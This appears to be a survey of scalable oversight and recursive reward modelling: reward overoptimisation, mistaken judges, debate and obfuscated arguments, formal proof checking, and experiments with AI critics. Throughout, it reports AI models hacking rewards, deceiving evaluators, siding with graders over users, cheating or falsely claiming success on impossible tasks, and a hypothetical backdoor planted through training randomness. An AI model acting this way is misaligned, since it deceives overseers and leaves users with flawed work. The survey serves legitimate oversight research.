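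The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Feedback gives information only about the answers compared, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. In the model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, answer quality follows a bell curve, so the best of N draws improves only as fast as √(log N). Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million therefore raises the limit by only about 40%. The formula also implies that K, which sets how far the policy may move, should grow in step with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the feedback, while a larger one risks overoptimisation.

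Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward when the labels were clean, and about 95% or 96% when random noise changed a third of them. A formula with log M instead of the square root of log M did almost as well in several of these tests, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. They selected from answers that an existing model had written, and proposed testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

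They also cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, can reduce the damage. But all these measurements compare a learned reward with the source of its labels, and in both sets of experiments that source was right by definition, whereas people can be wrong.

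### When the judge is mistaken about what happened

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects cases in which the feedback was wrong. In one from 2017, people training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball judged it from video and sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball. In a more recent experiment, a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed the model had completed a checklist. Wen and colleagues (2024) showed that language models can also mislead people who lack the time or skill to check computer programs or answers to questions. These people overestimated how well the models performed.

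To handle such cases, Lang and Forré propose to model what the judge believes and to credit the feedback to that belief instead of to what actually happened. They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. If λ_i is how strongly feature i is present and r_i is how much the person values it, then

true value = Σ λ_i r_i, but feedback = Σ ε_i r_i,

where ε_i is how strongly the person believes the feature to be present.

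Suppose the only features are grasping the ball and being near it, and the person values grasping at 1 and nearness at 0. The hand hovers in front of the ball, and the person thinks it has grasped the ball and gives feedback of 1. Then the person sees the same position from the side, realises the hand is only near the ball, and gives 0. A learner that ignores beliefs receives both 1 and 0 for the same behaviour, so its best estimate for hovering is 0.5. If the learner is also given the person's beliefs, the first feedback implies r_grasp + r_near = 1 and the second implies r_near = 0, so r_grasp must be 1.

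The first clip alone would not be enough to determine which feature the person liked. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs about the observations cover, in the sense of linear algebra, all the combinations of features that can occur. The judge may therefore be wrong about many individual clips, provided that the learner has an accurate model of how the judge gets them wrong.

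That proviso is hard to meet, because nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about, let alone a record of their beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a substitute is enough if its features can represent the same judgements, and they suggest building one from a large general-purpose AI model. Their work is theoretical and does not test this suggestion. Recursive reward modelling would instead correct the person's belief before they give feedback, by having an assistant tell them that the hand is only hovering.

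### Judges outside their familiar range

Wei Dai raised a more basic problem in the 2018 forum discussion of Leike and colleagues' proposal. People are known to be safe judges only in a narrow range of situations. A very intelligent AI that changed the user's surroundings to gain reward could quickly put the user in situations far outside that range.

Leike replied that this was obviously important, and that someone who supervises an AI has to be aligned too, or at least notice when their judgement is unreliable and ask for help or defer to some other process. DeepMind was thinking about the problem, but the paper dealt only with aligning one agent to one user, which Leike considered the hardest technical part of alignment.

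Dai doubted that the two problems can be cleanly separated. A user's preferences might make sense in familiar situations but be random elsewhere. An agent that maximised those preferences in an unfamiliar situation would be following them correctly, yet many people would not call it aligned. Dai accepted that assuming a safe user might be good practice for the full problem, but wanted researchers to be clear about what would remain unsolved.

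The objection applies directly to Assumption 1, which presupposes that the user has an intention for the reward model to learn. A user who gives noisy or mistaken feedback still wants something definite. But in a sufficiently strange situation, the user may not have a settled intention, and then no amount of data would make the reward model accurate.

### Policies that learn to please the grader

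An inner-misaligned policy might pursue high reward as its goal. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. The agent that circled the lagoon in the boat race was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of reward to pursue. A programming model would be seeking reward without hacking it if it noticed that it could cheat on a test but wrote honest code because it thought a grader would probably catch it. The user would get the code they wanted, but the model might cheat as soon as it expected no grader, or a careless one.

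Developers therefore cannot tell from good behaviour whether a model is seeking reward or doing what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their work. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, both were following the grader over the users.

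The two parties' preferences must conflict. In early trials, models that read about only one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it, so a model could adopt the grader's style to please users. The researchers used fine-tuning rather than prompts because a capable model might recognise a preference in its prompt as a test. To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

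They then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and completing the work. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion and the leadership preferred honesty, and 24% of the time if the preferences were swapped. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also generally rose during training.

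Reward hacking appears to strengthen the tendency. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 points in a version trained in reward hacking.

The results apply to programming tasks, and the grader in the documents was an automated code checker, not a reward model trained on human preferences. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

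If reward models trained on human feedback have the same effect, making them more accurate will not be enough, because a policy that correctly predicts the reward model's scores gets as much reward as one that shares the user's intentions. Højmark and colleagues add that training on a wider range of tasks may not help either, because a competent reward-seeker does well on those too. In a recursive scheme, a reward-seeking assistant would offer whatever criticism it expected the user to approve of.

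Researchers have begun to study why training makes some behaviours more common than others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread. The aim is to find and address the pressures that cause misaligned traits.

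The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses ideas from population genetics to predict how behaviours change during reinforcement learning, based on how common each one was beforehand and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. This worked better than using the starting frequency alone. In the simplest equation of this type, a behaviour's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise at a steady rate. A trick that appears in 1% of answers and gains 0.01 in log-odds per batch would reach 50% after about 460 batches and 99% after about 920. A small, consistent error in a reward model can therefore turn a rare trick into the policy's normal behaviour.

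Reward-seeking may spread in the same way because it increases reward in many tasks, whereas a trick specific to one task helps only in that task. A toy model in *Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Even if such reasoning is very rare at the start, it can dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. Recursive reward modelling would make its agents' training very diverse, especially if one model plays several roles in the tree and learns from a different reward model in each.

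## Second assumption: judging a result is easier than producing it

A reward model that learns perfectly is still only as good as the judgements it learns from. Leike and colleagues therefore also assume that people can often judge the result of a task more easily than they could produce it. If this is true, people can train agents to do things they cannot do themselves.

"Easier" can mean several things. Judging may take less labour, as tasting a soup takes less time than cooking it. It may take less insight, since a student can follow a proof without being able to come up with its main idea. Or it may be easier in the sense used in complexity theory, where the work of checking a solution grows more slowly than the work of finding one as the problem gets larger. A task can be easier to judge in one sense and not in another. Checking a thousand pages of arithmetic takes a lot of labour but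 no insight, while a research proposal takes ten minutes to read but may take more insight to judge than to write. Assistants can readily save labour, but it is less clear that they can supply insight, because the user still has to recognise it.

### What the recursion needs

In the recursive scheme, judging must be easier than producing at every level. Leike and colleagues say each assistant's task must be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to judge. Suppose a payment system takes 10,000 hours to write, and judging any piece of work takes a tenth as much effort as producing it. Then judging the system takes 1,000 hours, judging a report on it takes 100, judging a report on that report takes 10, and at the fourth level a person needs one hour. If judging takes half as much effort as producing, it takes 14 levels to get below an hour. If it takes as much effort, adding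 levels never produces a task that a person can handle.

The user also has to judge the help. If an assistant reports that a certain line of code lets an attacker skip the login, the user can check that line. It is much harder to tell whether the report is complete. Even if every flaw it lists is real, it may omit the worst one, and the user could only find this out by searching the code. Comparing two reports helps when one lists a flaw that the other omits, but it doesn't reveal flaws that both omit.

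In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argued that if evaluation is easier than generation, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over a similarly capable AI that produces the work. He did not expect this advantage to last indefinitely, but he thought it only had to last long enough for people to supervise a lot of alignment research done by AI.

### Puzzles, games, products and jobs

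Leike's first piece of evidence is mathematical. Most computer scientists believe P is not equal to NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. The question was still open in December 2026, but Leike points out that the algorithms people have found show the same gap, for example in searching for proofs.

However, a problem being in NP guarantees a quick check only when there is a solution to show. Someone who claims that a program has a flaw can point to it, but there may be nothing comparable to point to when the claim is that the program has no flaws, which is usually the claim that matters to the user.

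Leike also argues that any game worth watching must be easy to judge and hard to play well. Spectators of the video game StarCraft can tell who is ahead from the players' armies and economies, though few could play at that level. But people choose to watch games they can follow, so popular games are weak evidence about tasks that nobody chose for being easy to judge.

The assumption holds more clearly for some consumer products than for others. Comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one. But buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to find out what is in them, and Leike notes that low-quality products often flood such markets.

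His argument from jobs is that companies spend much less effort evaluating work than their employees spend doing it. If these evaluations were worthless, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest. This is reasonable, but companies also learn from sales and complaints whether the work was good. A user who has to judge a plan before anyone carries it out has no such feedback.

### Peer review at a machine-learning conference

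Leike's most detailed evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take three hours each, or 12 in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them and 94% of the time on which to choose as the best. Leike called this agreement incredibly high, given that reviewing took about a hundredth of the effort of writing.

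These figures look weaker when compared with chance. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. Two committees choosing at random would have agreed about 65% of the time, because both would have rejected most papers. For the best papers, random choices would also have produced about 94% agreement. One committee singled out 29 papers and the other 25, but only three were on both lists.

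Leike also compares the NeurIPS figures with the agreement rate between OpenAI's contractors, which he puts at 70–80%. But two contractors choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time, so 73% agreement on that task is a bigger improvement on chance than 77% at NeurIPS.

The reviewers disagreed about a third less often than chance would predict, and some of the remaining disagreement was over papers that could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. Still, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the other committee had decided.

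Reviewers who agree can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that both accept papers with many references. The committees would agree with each other, and both would be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence had run the first NeurIPS experiment in 2014, and seven years later they counted the citations to that year's papers. Among 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between review scores and citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced to other outlets, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. However, citations are only a rough measure of quality, and the narrower range of scores among accepted papers makes a correlation harder to detect.

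If the same pattern holds for AI-written research, human judgements will help train a weak agent more than a strong one. At first, reviewers can steer the agent away from poor papers. Once most of its papers are good enough to pass, reviewers' scores contain little information about which are better, and the agent may learn to please reviewers in ways other than writing better papers, such as adding references.

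Reviewers also mostly have to trust authors' accounts of their own experiments. That trust may be reasonable among colleagues who have a reputation to lose, but it is a poor basis for training an agent that is rewarded for writing convincing papers.

### Tasks that are harder to judge than to do

Leike and colleagues note one exception to their assumption. Anyone can answer a yes-or-no question, and a guess has a good chance of being right, but the user has to know the correct answer to judge the response. They propose asking for an explanation too, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

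Leike later added examples from security. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters and is practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can easily hash a picture of a dog, but nobody can tell from the string alone what the picture showed, or that it was a picture at all. An explanation would help here too. If the producer cooperates and hands over the picture, the user can hash it again and compare the results.

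Work designed to fool a judge may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. Leike's example is a malicious AI system that writes code for training another model. By controlling the random numbers used in training, it could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss the flaw. Even very skilled judges have such gaps. Go programs that play better than any human can still lose to simple strategies that exploit their weaknesses.

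Programmers usually judge code by running it. But if the code might break out of its test environment, they have to review it before running it, and Leike concedes that rewriting the program could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can determine for every program whether it will do something harmful. The theorem does not rule out checking particular programs, so users could insist on code written to be easy to check, although it might be slower or more expensive.

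Recursive reward modelling must handle deceptive work even if no agent intends to deceive, because training rewards flaws that judges overlook.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Asking for an explanation only helps if the user, or an assistant, can find the flaw in a bad one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests of debate with human debaters and judges, which found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and prime numbers provide a simple illustration.

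If n is an odd prime, then dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91 the remainder is 64, which proves that 91 is not prime without giving its factors, 7 and 13. More reliable tests of this type work for numbers with hundreds of digits, whose factors may be too hard to find.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. The debater argues in two parts that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater has run a primality test and knows that at least one part is false, but can't reliably say which without finding the factors. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each part into smaller claims. If the argument ends up with a million steps and one is false, a judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

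Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain that errors in the test's proof are much easier to find. They were more worried about their physics questions, and thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every one of them. To construct one, a debater supports the wrong answer with a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true anyway, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to make the wrong answer look well supported.

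An honest argument can look just as suspicious. Some of the honest physics arguments had about 30 steps when less than half of the argument was written out. If an argument depends on 60 steps, and each independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that they are all correct is only 55%. A judge who rejects every argument that might hide a flaw will therefore reject many sound ones.

The problem arises because a model's own reasons may be nothing like an explanation that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an AI's computation can be short even when the explanation a human could judge is far too long for the AI to write out. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show such a long argument was true by examining small parts of it. They came to think this was too optimistic, because the proofs behind it assumed debaters with unlimited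 computing power.

Leike replied that recursive reward modelling could easily handle the prime number example, because people can learn how the test works and accept the test's result as evidence. In other cases, a model might have a reliable intuition that it cannot justify. If the model writes code that depends on a number being prime but offers no evidence, the assistant can point this out and the user can discard the code, whether the model was lying or was right but unable to explain why. Some good work would be lost, but Leike thought this might not matter much for alignment research.

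This reply deals with missing evidence better than with obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, every step has support, and nearly all of that support is sound, so the assistant has no specific gap to point to.

### Rewarding honest estimates of doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses the problem by changing the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the error. The debate continues with the subclaim she picked, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

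Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, and she and Bob both know that exactly one is false but not which one. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can still reject her conclusion, because he knows that one subclaim is false.

The drawback is that Bob can treat an honest argument the same way. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on all of them, Bob can still say that one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 off on any subclaim Alice might pick, so she has little to gain by correcting him.

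The main theorem therefore requires Alice to have a stable argument, in which small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρ·ε. An argument that depends on all ten subclaims has ρ = 10. In the paper's example of a stable argument, two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to make that conclusion false, so ρ is 4, even if there are hundreds of studies.

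Alice must also be able to answer every subquestion in her argument correctly. Each round can have only a few subclaims, because the computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with their number. If these conditions hold for almost all questions, and training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, Alice will answer almost all questions correctly. The guarantee holds only on average, so any single answer could still be wrong. If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right, so the method gives up some correct answers for safety.

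The theorem itself was hard to check. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made the theorem wrong, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error. The result also does not automatically apply to recursive reward modelling, where the user judges the assistant's help separately. The researchers still want to test their ideas in practical experiments with language models.

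### What a computer can check

Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so they may not suit prover-estimator debate. The researchers suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical claims in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for less precise claims.

Recent work in mathematics shows how much better such checks can be than human reading. Groups are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, and the classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to translate the proof into Lean, producing 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

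The work exposed errors that mathematicians had missed in the published arguments for the classification, though the classification itself was correct. Most were minor, such as mistakes in tables, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team proved this theorem by a different route. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported that one flaw had stood for nearly 40 years (*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞*, 2026).

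Experts can also miss the same flaw because they trust one another. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Axiom's software flagged a gap in the proof of a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, who had stated an assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked his colleagues about the assumption. They said that it made sense and that Aumann knew it.

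In formal mathematics, judging a proof is much easier than producing one, and nobody has to read 43.1 million lines of code. But even with a perfect proof checker, someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The mathematician John Baez noted that Aristotle, an AI program from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof for one of Paul Erdős's problems by exploiting an error in how someone had written the problem in formal language. The proof was valid but did not solve the problem Erdős had posed, which makes this a form of reward hacking.

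Most tasks have no formal statement to check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't say how they know. The hard ones are those where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies. For example, physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, until work by Michelson and Morley, and then Einstein, led them to abandon the idea.

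### Whether people can judge alignment research

Leike argued that an AI system would not have to be fully aligned to do useful alignment research, because people could discard any work they could not rigorously evaluate. Some of the work might have clear criteria for correctness. For example, an AI that proves theorems would be useful for alignment research, and a proof checker could verify its output.

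He also pointed out that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers also have a problem. Someone who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else, and every developer of advanced AI would have to find a solution independently. This is a good reason to hope that the assumption is true, but not evidence for it. Leike acknowledged that his examples from other fields did not prove the assumption for alignment research, though he thought they strongly suggested it.

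Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute are less optimistic. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. The research has to end in an overall assessment of how likely the next AI is to be secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers cannot safely put that AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of its honesty, and judge how much the results show. Later experiments usually correct such judgements in physics, but in alignment people might only discover the error after deploying a misaligned AI.

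They also have to combine many pieces of evidence, which can go wrong even if each piece is sound. Suppose ten studies all indicate that an AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be more common when copies of one model do the research.

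This is part of their answer to the argument that human researchers face the same problem. They also expect training to shift an agent's mistakes towards those that reviewers overlook. These may include mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have little time for each result.

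So far, many such errors are fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from 2026 in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The developers could recognise the deception because they knew the tasks were impossible, but a reviewer of new research usually lacks that kind of knowledge.

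Recursive reward modelling could still help. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing up an evaluation is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. But some parts will remain difficult, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a different model. They also argue that existing oversight methods lack a satisfactory way to combine uncertain judgements that may share the same errors. Leike's case is therefore stronger for the code, proofs and individual experiments in alignment research than for the final judgement of whether an AI is safe.

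It is unclear how far this assumption holds for alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying it with tasks whose answers are already known, such as tasks that an expert can judge but a layperson cannot, or research problems that people solved after a model's training cutoff. If laypeople with AI assistance reached the same verdicts as the experts, that would be evidence that assistance can make such work easier to judge.

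## Experiments in which AI assistants help people judge

In the simplest test of recursive reward modelling, one AI assistant helps a person judge one piece of work. Researchers have run such tests since 2022, when language models had just become good enough to criticise realistic text. Some tests count the flaws that people find, while others check whether people reach the right verdict. Assistants have increased the number of flaws found much more reliably than they have improved the accuracy of verdicts.

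### Critics of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Contractors then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could copy or edit.

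Contractors with this help found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54% for contractors working alone. The average rating they gave these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Longer lists of flaws could mean that people had accepted bad criticisms, so the researchers had contractors write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Contractors found the flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. With help, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, but these figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

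Saunders and colleagues point out that the task was not very hard. It took people ten minutes at most, so help could make little difference, and most of the extra flaws were minor. They had first tried asking people to compare two summaries, which is the kind of judgement a reward model learns from, but found this harder to work with. Their measurements also suggested that the model could detect some flaws that it could not point out, which they called the discriminator-critique gap.

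Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. This was encouraging for a scheme that trains increasingly capable agents. The researchers had no strong reason to think the pattern would always hold, and they did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

### Non-experts with a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues wanted tasks that were too hard for their participants but had known answers. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the people supervising it but less capable than experts. The experts' answers serve only to check the result. One group answered exam questions on subjects such as law and medicine. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it. Participants could ask Anthropic's chat model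 anything they liked.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People using the model clearly did better than people or the model alone, but the experiment was small. Each group had only five people, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did so well without help. These two scored 84% and 89% alone, which was higher than the others averaged with the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which supervisors of an advanced AI would not. They were overconfident too: when a group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

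It is also unclear how much judging the participants did. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the data and finds that on the exam questions, people were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This would fit a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others, for an expected score of 55%. If the model is right on 60% of the questions the person doesn't know, copying it on those raises the score to 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%, without the person evaluating any of the model's answers. These numbers are invented but close to the real ones.

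Longer conversations may also simply reflect harder questions, and the strategy does not explain the results on the stories. But if it explains even part of the gain on the exam questions, that part will shrink as models learn everything their users know.

### Critics of code

OpenAI's next critic was closer to the original proposal because it learned from people's judgements of its help. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, which they could do well because they knew where the bug was. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used its scores to train a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT.

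CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted, contractors preferred model-written criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer along with the criticism, and in 24% of these cases gave the answer a substantially lower rating. Second contractors who saw no criticism gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference is because the critic had selected suspicious answers, which is also useful.

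However, the critic reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Contractors who edited its list wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They removed some of the false alarms, but their reviews still contained more than those written without the critic.

Longer criticisms caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. Their software generated 28 criticisms and kept the one with the highest value of

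r + λ·n,

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the criticism flags, and λ sets how much an extra flagged passage is worth. They did not know which value of λ would produce the best training data.

The bugs were in short pieces of code, so the experiment does not show that a critic could help with a payment system of 200,000 lines. It also measured the quality of the criticisms, not whether people then reached the right verdict. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes a separate test of this, in which people had to decide whether programs were correct without running them. Those with the critic did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

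### More bugs found, fewer correct verdicts

An assistant can help people find more flaws and still make their verdicts less accurate. In an invented example, a reviewer judges 100 programs, 20 of which have a serious bug.

| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Sound programs rejected, out of 80 | 4 | 12 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 84 | 82 |

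The critic raises the share of bugs found from 40% to 70%, but its false alarms cause more wrong verdicts than its real discoveries prevent.

The assisted verdicts may still be better for training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In the example, 14% of the programs that the reviewer approves alone are buggy, compared with 8% of those approved with the critic. But false alarms do more harm if they are consistent, because the policy will learn to avoid a sound technique if the critic always objects to it. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could introduce new biases of this kind while removing some human ones.

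A reviewer who cannot assess a criticism may defer to the assistant because it is usually right. Accuracy can then rise on average, but the reviewer stops catching the assistant's mistakes.

### When people defer to the assistant

Assisted people should at least do better than someone who accepts everything the AI says. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments that made this comparison. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI was right most of the time, and its initial answers were right on exactly three of the four. People got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the AI, less than the 75% they would have got by accepting its initial answers. Half of the participants also saw arguments for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, though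 they did better on the questions where the AI was wrong.

In the second experiment, people had more time and could use the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, for checking its answer. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The list did not help, even though experts had found that when GPT-4 was wrong, at least one question on the list was likely to lead research in a useful direction. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers during their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

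Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) by relying on people only where the AI was unsure. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. An AI rater with a search engine was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI rater was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using the human verdicts on those sentences removed about 30 errors and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the 89.3% is probably slightly too high.

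They then tested nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Only showing people search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence, significantly improved their accuracy. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to about 85%, when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts neither misled nor helped people.

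When several people judged each difficult sentence with the help of this evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because these people could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, practised raters without help brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. By then, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy. Jain and colleagues concluded that the best form of help changes as people improve.

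Similar methods have done less well on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined the answers of more than 420 people with those of GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from reading comprehension to detecting deception. Choosing between human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

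On a small set of questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. This was slightly above the AI's own 37.7%, but most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions.

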